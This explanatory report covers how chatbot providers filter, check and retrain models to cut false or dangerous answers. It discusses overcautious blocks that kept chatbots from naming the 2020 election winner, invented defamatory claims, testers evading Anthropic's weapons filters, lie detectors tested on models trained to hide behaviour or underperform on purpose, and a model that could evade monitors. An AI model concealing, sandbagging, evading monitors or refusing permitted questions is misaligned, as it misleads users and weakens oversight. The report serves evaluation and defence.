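A provider can also give a large language model a written policy and ask it whether a text breaks the policy. To change this filter, the provider only has to edit the policy, which can include exceptions such as "unless the reply says that the date has changed". But the provider has to pay for a large model to process every message, and the model may not follow the policy, which is itself a prompt. Sharma and colleagues first tried such classifiers, then switched to trained ones, which cost less to run and could be retrained when testers found a gap. They kept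 a written policy, but had a large model use it to generate training examples. The policy lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, as well as forbidden ones, because a classifier trained without the permitted subjects flags too many harmless questions.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose users ask about a tax deadline in 200 of 100,000 messages, and the provider wants to send them to the tax office's website. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

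| Threshold | Deadline questions redirected | Deadline questions missed | Other messages redirected by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 196 | 4 | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 50 more questions and causes 180 more mistakes, fewer than four per extra question caught. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches only 26 more questions and causes 2,800 more mistakes, about 108 per extra question. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, because moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

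Developers often start by deciding how many mistakes they can accept. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then measured how much dangerous material still got through.

The number of mistakes a filter can acceptably make depends on the action it triggers. A user who is wrongly redirected loses a few seconds, but one whose conversation ends in an error loses the answer. If the filter only sends the exchange to a better classifier, the user doesn't notice, so the threshold can be very low. Developers therefore first use a classifier that needs little compute, and send only the doubtful cases to one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for detecting objects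 in images, which used a quick first check to discard most of the image.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of filters. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. In an automated test with disguised requests about chemical weapons, Claude refused more than 95% with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of real traffic and use 23.7% more computing power.

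The 2026 successor checks the reply together with the question, since some replies look harmless on their own. A linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a small language model trained as a classifier. The final score gives the probe's and the classifier's scores roughly equal weight. For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

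Determined users can evade filters, so the researchers also paid testers to try to evade them. The table compares the new system with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate designs.

| Design | Computing cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious breaches per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
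| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest gain is that the new system uses less compute. The figures in the second column are relative to the older filters' compute, not to Claude's. If the rebuilt filters added about as much compute as the original ones, the new system adds 0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8% to the compute needed to run Claude.

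The new design accounts for only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The last step raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The 5.1 in the bottom row comes from a single breach in about 198,000 queries. At the previous design's rate, one would expect between one and two breaches in that many queries, so the testers did not show that the final system is harder to breach than the one before it.

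Even a 0.05% refusal rate comes to 50,000 refusals in 100 million exchanges, and the figures don't show how many of those were mistakes.

None of these classifiers checks whether an answer is true. "30 June" would score close to zero on all of them. Accuracy makes an answer more dangerous here, since Sharma and colleagues were worried about people who can't check scientific claims themselves and need reliable instructions. Developers have also built classifiers that try to detect false statements, but those generally need either evidence to check a statement against or some sign of the model's uncertainty. A provider that wants to use an ordinary filter against false answers usually has to filter by topic.

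### The same topic, true or false

A filter on tax deadlines gives a high score to both "The deadline is 30 June" and "The deadline is 31 May" because they are about the same topic, so it blocks both, whichever is true. It can stop the false answer, but it can supply the true one only if someone has written it into the fixed message and keeps it up to date. If the assistant is right about tax deadlines 90% of the time, the filter removes nine true answers for every false one.

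In 2024 Google and Microsoft accepted this drawback for questions about election results. *Google's and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won* (Gilbert, 2024), published in Wired, reported that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not name Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 US presidential election or give results for any other election in the world. Google confirmed that Gemini withheld all election results worldwide, according to The Decoder.

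This was deliberate. The Washington Post's *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* reported that both companies considered it less risky to send users to their search engines. A test by the German newsroom Correctiv (2024) gives that view some support. In May 2024 it asked three chatbots twelve questions about politics, climate change and Covid-19 in German, English and Russian. Gemini refused to answer very simple questions, but Copilot mixed up the leading candidates in the European elections, and ChatGPT recommended Telegram channels that did not exist.

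Still, the result of the 2020 election was not in doubt, and a model would rarely have got it wrong. The filters treated a question about it like one about next week's polling hours because both were about elections. A refusal can also mislead, since someone who has heard that the election was stolen might take it as a sign that the result is unsettled.

X, by contrast, let Grok answer election questions in the summer of 2024. Within hours of Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok gave users false information about states' ballot deadlines. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, wrote to Elon Musk on 5 August to call for immediate changes (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They wanted Grok to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association, instead of answering.

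On 21 August X told the Minnesota Secretary of State that it had changed Grok to direct users to Vote.gov, a US government site, when their questions contained election-related terms. Fortune (2024) reported that the notice appeared above Grok's answer and did not replace it. Users kept the true answers that a block would have removed, but they could still get a false deadline directly below the link to the right one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people follow the link, which none of these accounts measured.

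### Blocking a person's name

ChatGPT had a much narrower filter, which covered a few people's names. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation. ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response. An Ars Technica report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

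At least two of the names belonged to people ChatGPT had falsely accused of serious wrongdoing. It had claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI eventually added a filter on his name, according to TechSpot. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, dated the filter to April 2023 in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Turley later complained that the chatbot had first defamed and then deleted him, according to the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025).

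These blocks were reliable, but they also stopped every true statement that contained the name, including statements about other people who shared it. A teacher with a David Mayer on the class list could not have used ChatGPT to sort it. Willison (2024) noted that the blocks affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. The model itself had not changed, so software that used it through OpenAI's programming interface could still produce the names, and presumably the false claims too.

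Two legal complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, concern the same limitation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the group's founder, told Fortune that he was that person. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

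OpenAI explains that a model has no entry for a person that someone could edit. Each training text changes a huge number of weights slightly, and later texts change them again. OpenAI can't easily find the texts about someone either. Responding to a separate complaint from the Netherlands, it said that its training data had no index by person. It could search for an exact identifier such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person. Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed that case after OpenAI supplied the data it held (*Record of Amicable Resolution*, 2025). OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified details out of future training.

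noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself and got an invented story in which he had murdered two of his sons. The story gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating it once it began searching the web for information about people. However, noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that neither hiding false data nor displaying a warning satisfies the law, which also covers data that a company processes internally. The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

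Neither complaint has led to a published decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission now has both because OpenAI's European headquarters are in Ireland. The first reached the commission's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending that December. In late November 2026, noyb listed the Holmen complaint as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

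The outcome is hard to predict. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) points out that it isn't settled whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the one large European fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT, €15 million in Italy, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

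In May 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterpart in Alberta found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models it has since retired. They noted that OpenAI had dealt with some harmful false claims only after they appeared, and had given no assurance that similar ones were unlikely. The federal regulator treated the accuracy complaint as conditionally resolved, partly because of newer measures such as web search. OpenAI still blocks some outputs. PPC Land (2026) reports that when someone asks OpenAI to delete their data, it puts their verified details on a blocklist, since it can't reverse the training.

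### When blocking is worth it

The most obvious advantage of a filter is speed. A provider that learns of a defamatory answer in the morning can block it by noon, while retraining would take days at best and might not work. Amazon told The Washington Post that when its assistant Alexa gives an inaccurate answer, "we quickly block the content". But such a fix can be narrow. According to the same article, slightly different wordings of the question about 2020 got strange answers from Alexa, including one about the 2024 Republican contest in Iowa.

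A filter is also predictable, at least once it triggers. A fixed message contains no hallucinations, and it doesn't change even if a user repeatedly insists that the deadline is 30 June. Staff can check the message once, and a lawyer can approve it. If the filter uses a word rule, staff can also work out in advance exactly which texts will trigger it.

Whether a filter is worth the correct answers it blocks depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm an error does. In the study of seven chatbots that NPR reported on, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. If a right answer scores 1 point, a blocked answer 0 and a wrong answer −k, answering scores 0.861 − 0.139k on average. This is lower than the score for blocking when k is more than about 6.2. Someone who misses a registration deadline loses their vote, so a provider could reasonably decide that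 a wrong answer is more than six times as bad as a right one is good.

The case for a filter is stronger if it sends the user to an official website. Suppose the link is worth half as much as a right answer, and a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good. The redirect is then better when 0.861 − 0.139k is less than 0.5, or when k is more than about 2.6. For questions about who won the 2020 election, where the error rate is perhaps 0.1%, k would have to be more than about 500. A filter on "questions about how and when to vote" is therefore much easier to defend than one on "elections", although the classifier has to make a finer distinction.

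The case for a block also changes over time. A block on answers about tax deadlines makes sense in the week when the tax office moves the date, but much less once the assistant can find the new page. Most users who lose a true answer don't know what they have missed, so few will complain, and a block can easily stay in place after it stops being useful. OpenAI removed its block on David Mayer's name within days of the publicity, but the one on Brian Hood's was still there in December 2024, about twenty months after the date Edwards gives for the filter.

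## Looking facts up and checking answers before they are shown

A filter can block the answer "30 June", but it can't supply the new deadline, 31 May. An assistant that searches the web can find that date if the search returns the tax office's current page and the model reads it correctly. Either step may fail, so a provider can also add a detector that checks each reply for false statements before the user sees it.

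### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval begins with a query, which the model or the software around it writes. If the user asks about a form and then types "and when is it due?", the query has to include the form's name. The software sends the query to a search engine or uses it to search documents that the provider keeps.

To search its own collection, the software usually converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the query q in the same way and compares it with each passage d by the cosine of the angle between them:

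similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This score reflects what a passage is about, so last year's page on the tax deadline scores nearly the same as this year's. The software needs another rule, such as a preference for recent pages, to put the right one first.

The software then selects the best few results. Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, varied how many results the model Claude Sonnet 4 received. The model answered 82.4% of a set of factual questions correctly with two results and 87.4% with six, and giving it more than six did not improve accuracy further.

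Finally, the software pastes the selected passages into the model's input, usually with their web addresses, and the model writes an answer with citation markers that the software turns into links. The model generates these markers the same way as the rest of its text, so it can link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it.

Many services store search results and reuse them when someone asks the same question again. When Boateng and colleagues repeated a set of 500 questions, stored results cut the average response time from 4.6 to 1.5 seconds. But a stored page on tax deadlines can go out of date within a day, so the software has to discard it much sooner than a page about the French Revolution.

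### What searching adds

Boateng and colleagues also compared models with and without their built-in search on SimpleQA and FreshQA. SimpleQA has short factual questions, many of them obscure. FreshQA has questions about things that change, such as who won the most recent Super Bowl. The table shows the results for the three models from 2025.

| Model | SimpleQA, without → with search | FreshQA, without → with search | Median response time on SimpleQA | Search price per 1,000 questions |
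|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.2% → 90.5% | 52.6% → 75.2% | 1.3 → 4.7 seconds | $10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3% → 85.9% | 61.0% → 75.2% | 1.6 → 3.1 seconds | $35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9% → 88.7% | 62.6% → 75.6% | 6.0 → 5.1 seconds | $35 |

Search narrowed the wide gap between the models on SimpleQA to five points or less, so it largely made up for what the weaker ones lacked. On FreshQA, which has questions like the one about the tax deadline, all three still got about a quarter wrong with search. A likely reason is that the web contains both the old answers and the new ones. Search also gave only modest gains on questions that require combining several facts.

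Some waits were much longer than the median. One in twenty of Claude Sonnet 4's answers with search took more than 15 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly faster with search, perhaps because it spent less time reasoning.

A model that already makes few errors has less to gain from looking facts up. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports a hallucination rate of 1.1 to 3.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, another 2025 model, on three sets of prompts. With browsing, the range was 0.7 to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Questions from real users seem to be harder. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.8% of the same model's answers contained at least one major false claim, compared with 22.0% for the older o3.

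Results like these depend on the search engine as well as the model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) separates the two by giving every model the same engine. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in that test while searching less often than the other top models, so a provider can't assume that more searches lead to better answers.

### Wrong pages and bad sources

Retrieval is especially hard for news, because the relevant pages are new and some of them are false. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The EBU was still citing that figure in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for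 AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

The 45% figure includes answers with sourcing problems, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, and 20% contained hallucinated details or outdated information. Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The EBU and BBC also noted that assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study.

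NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard linked both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

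The headline omits the rise in correct answers, from about 51 to 65 in every 100. The chatbots answered 31 more questions per 100, getting roughly 14 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the average score fell slightly, from 33 points to 30. If wrong answers lose more than that, as they should for questions about tax deadlines, the 2024 chatbots were clearly better on this test because they declined to answer more often.

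Later rates are lower. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The claims, chatbots and marking differed between tests, so it is hard to say how much of the change is real improvement.

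NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a first page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as a failure only if nothing in it challenged the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, although Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives.

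An AI assistant can repeat a false claim from a bad source, as Meta AI did in one answer. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and had spread through pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

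*DeepStress* (2026) tested search agents, which are models that carry out a series of searches by themselves, by giving them only false documents about the fact in question. The agents still answered many questions correctly from HotpotQA, a collection published in 2018, because they could rely on memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, where they had to rely on the documents, accuracy fell almost to zero. A model's memory therefore protects it from false pages mainly on questions for which it hardly needed to search. Memory makes things worse for the new tax deadline, since the model remembers the old one, 30 June.

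### Choosing the sources chooses the answers

A provider can decide which sites the software may search and which it ranks first. ChatEurope, a European media project, says its chatbot bases its answers exclusively on vetted news articles. A tax assistant could use only the tax office's website. That would exclude most bad sources, but the assistant would repeat any mistake on the site and would find nothing for questions the site doesn't cover.

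Whoever controls which sources an assistant uses can slant its answers without making any sentence false. When xAI told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, users found the instruction by reading the system prompt. If xAI had removed those sources from the search index instead, the prompt would have looked normal, and users could have noticed only by comparing many answers with other search engines' results.

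Letting an assistant use any source is also a choice. In September 2026 the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures, because some narratives may have had little other coverage. According to NPR, University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

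Outsiders can find it hard to tell which sources a provider prefers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the summaries that Google places above its search results. Almost 30% of the sites cited in those summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first-page results.

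This contradicts earlier research, which found that the summaries cited less credible sites than ordinary search did. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their finer scale, since the earlier study only sorted sites into broad classes. Their scale covers mainly news sites, and about 40% of the citations had no score. Publishers also affect which sites are cited, because a site that blocks Google from quoting it will be missing from the summaries.

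### Checking an answer claim by claim

A model can write something that the page in its input doesn't support, even when the page is good. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in Google's summaries. They checked answers that Google had already published, but a provider could run the same kind of check before showing a reply.

First, a language model splits the answer into claims, each stating one fact and making sense on its own. "It's due on 31 May, and you can file it online" becomes two claims, with the name of the form in place of "it". The model then compares each claim with the text of every cited page and assigns one of five labels.

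| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%. One summary said that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, while its sources described a single loop around it. The 7.0% is probably too high, because the researchers could not check social media posts and videos, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five sites that the summaries cited most. Claims were not much more likely to be supported when their sources were credible, so a better list of sites would not fix most of this problem.

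The checker was good at judging claims but worse at finding them, and any false statement it fails to extract goes unchecked. People agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they reviewed. In a separate sample of 100 summaries, the step that splits text into claims produced very few bad claims but missed 273 facts, about one in six.

Claim checking can catch a false answer whether the model lacked the fact or had it but answered differently, as long as the documents contain the truth. It can also catch a falsehood that the model was instructed to give in its system prompt. But if the assistant wrongly answered 30 June because it found last year's guidance, a check against that guidance will label the answer "Clear". To catch a bad source, the checker needs documents from elsewhere, such as the results of a new search limited to official sites.

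Even with the right document, a model can misjudge a claim. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) gave models claims to judge, first without evidence and then with the correct evidence. The evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on one collection of claims, but only modestly on another.

Claim checking also can't detect what an answer leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, cites an audit in which the vast majority of summaries about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards. Every sentence in such a summary could still have a supporting page. Researchers can attach statistical guarantees to the claims that pass a check, but those guarantees don't cover omissions.

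### Asking the same question several times

Another detector needs no documents. It has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measures how much the answers disagree. When the model is guessing, its answers will often differ each time.

Comparing the wording would not work, because "30 June" and "the last day of June" are the same answer. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a solution in *Nature*. Their method uses a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups:

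H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. Suppose that out of ten answers, five give 31 May, three give 30 June and two give 15 July. The entropy is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49. If all ten give the same date, it is 0. The provider picks a threshold and treats any answer above it as unreliable.

This works best when the model lacks a fact and guesses. But a model that learned the old deadline from years of documents will give 30 June all ten times, and the entropy of 0 will make the answer look safe. The method also misses most errors caused by bad pages or the provider's instructions, because every sample starts from the same input. If the model has the fact but answers wrongly, the samples will differ only if the error appears in some of them and not others. The method will therefore miss the error when an assistant gives in to a user's pushback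 in every sample.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also use a probe like the ones in Anthropic's filters to look for signs of dishonesty. They collect the model's internal activity during honest answers and during lies, then fit coefficients that separate the two. Such a probe should be most useful when the model represents a fact internally but states something else, including when the system prompt tells it to. If the model wrongly represents 30 June as the true deadline, the probe has no lie to detect, whether the date came from training or from an old page. A probe trained to detect uncertainty could flag some gaps in the model's knowledge, but it would also miss confident errors.

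To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which the model represents the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that many earlier tests lacked evidence of this. The study tried four detectors. Two were probes on the model's internal activity, one of which took its reading after asking the model "did you lie?". The third was a classifier that used the probabilities the model gave to answers to unrelated questions. The fourth was a language model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

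In tests on 31 open models, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones when a prompt caused the lying. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a habit or deliberately poor performance in mathematics. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. The two probes and the probability classifier scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained models, the classifier fell to 0.50, one probe to 0.52, and the probe that used the question "did you lie?" to 0.65.

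Only the detector that read the reasoning still performed well, at 0.82. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

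An ordinary assistant whose system prompt tells it to hide a rule change is closer to the prompted models, on which the probes did fairly well. But the provider wrote that prompt and doesn't need a probe to find the instruction. A probe would be more useful to an outside auditor who can't see the prompt, if the provider allowed access to the model's activity.

A provider can also train a model to detect lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, part of an Anthropic research programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. In some settings, the models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In others, they denied abilities they had or switched to a user's wrong opinion. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation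 and answer whether the assistant had lied.

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had no special training.

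The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each kind of lie. Training on one kind of pretended inability helped them detect another, but training on false factual claims did not help them detect lies told while playing a role. The labels may partly explain this, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer. In one setting, a star beside a wrong option led models to choose it, and they justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's effect, training cannot teach the model to report it.

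Asking a large model worked much better. Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, although some conversations contained explicit instructions to lie, which a careful reader would notice. Models were generally better at judging a conversation as an outside observer than at answering "Did you lie?" about themselves. Training the assistant on a detector's results is riskier than using them to check it, because the assistant may learn to evade the detector.

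In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### One million answers

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare false answers are. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, 2% of them false, and a detector flags 80% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones.

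| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| True answers | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flagged answers are false, about one in four, because true answers are so much more common. If the provider blocks everything the detector flags, false answers fall from 2% to 0.43% of those users see, but about three true answers are blocked for each false one. By the scoring rule for abstaining, this is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.1 times the reward for a right one.

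The same detector's flags are correct much more often where errors are common. If 10% of the answers were false, 64% of the flagged ones would be false, but if 0.1% were false, fewer than 2% of the flagged ones would be. A provider might therefore run the detector on questions about recent rule changes but not on school arithmetic.

The detector in this example is also a good one, with an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. That is close to what Hopkins and colleagues reached on familiar lies. On unfamiliar lies, they reached 0.70 to 0.75. A detector at that level with the same false-alarm rate would catch only about 18 to 25% of the false answers, and more than nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes.

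### Delay and computing cost

The table gives rough figures for each method. Those for claim checking and repeated answers are estimates from the steps involved.

| Method | Added delay | Added computing or price |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Typically 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, sometimes far more | 1 to 3.5 cents per question, plus the cost of processing the fetched text |
| Claim checking | Several seconds after the reply is complete | Two more uses of a model, one of which reads every cited page |
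| Ten answers compared by meaning | About the time of one more reply, if generated in parallel, plus the comparisons | About ten times the cost of generating one answer, plus up to 45 comparisons |
| Probe on internal activity | Almost none | Less than 0.01% of the work of running even a small model |
| Model that reads the reasoning or conversation | The time a second model needs to read it | One more use of a model |

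Using an outside company's search can be much cheaper than using a model's built-in search. Averaged over the five models that Boateng and colleagues tested, one such company's results gave 86.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for $1.80 per 1,000 questions, compared with 87.7% for $20 with built-in search. On FreshQA, built-in search had a larger lead, 72.6% to 68.0%, which matters more for anyone asking about deadlines.

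Google's summaries contained about 13 claims on average and typically cited eight pages. At 2,000 tokens per page, the checker has to read 16,000 tokens per answer, which costs 1.6 cents at $1 per million tokens. If the provider checks the claims first, the user can't read the reply as the model writes it. The provider could instead show the reply immediately and correct it afterwards, but by then the user may already have written down a wrong date.

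As with filters, a provider can use the cheap method first and the expensive one only where needed. Checking the claims in all 1,000,000 answers would cost about $16,000, while checking only the 65,000 that a probe had flagged would cost about $1,040. The claim checker could clear many of the 49,000 true answers that the probe had flagged, so most users would notice only a short wait. The 4,000 false answers that the probe missed would go unchecked.

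## Retraining the model to be accurate and honest

Retraining changes the model's weights so that it produces fewer false answers. Checking every answer makes each one slower and more expensive, and leaves the model just as likely to write "30 June" the next time. To retrain the model, the provider trains a copy while the old version continues to serve users, tests the copy, and then switches users to it.

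### Three ways to retrain

In supervised fine-tuning, the provider collects questions paired with good answers written by people or another model. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights to make each fragment of a good answer more likely to follow the text before it. The model learns to imitate these answers, but it sees no examples of answers to avoid.

Preference training adds that information. Each example has a question and two answers, with a label saying which is better. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For an answer y, let

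Δ(y) = log(probability of y under the new model / probability of y under the original).

Training then reduces

−log σ(β × [Δ(better answer) − Δ(worse answer)]),

where β is a positive constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a reward signal scores each one, so training doesn't need ready-made answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version that most of this research uses, training subtracts the group's average reward from each score. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely, especially the last. The model learns from its current mistakes, whereas pairs of answers collected in advance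 may show mistakes it no longer makes.

A model can also stumble on ways of scoring well that its developers never intended. They therefore train it to maximise the average of

reward − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original).

An answer that the original model would rarely have written now needs a much higher reward to be worthwhile. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

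### Training for factual accuracy

To train for accuracy, developers need a score for how true an answer is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, showed how to get one without human checkers. They had a small model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and another model checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia article. A biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. The ten biographies of each person made 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring one in each pair became the preferred answer for DPO.

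Llama 2 7B's biographies of people who were not in the training set contained an average of 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect claims, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Human checkers confirmed a similar gain on an older Llama model.

A second version did not use Wikipedia. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. Errors in the biographies fell about as much as with the first version, but the number of correct claims also fell, to 11.3. This version rewards any answer the model gives consistently, so it would also reward "30 June".

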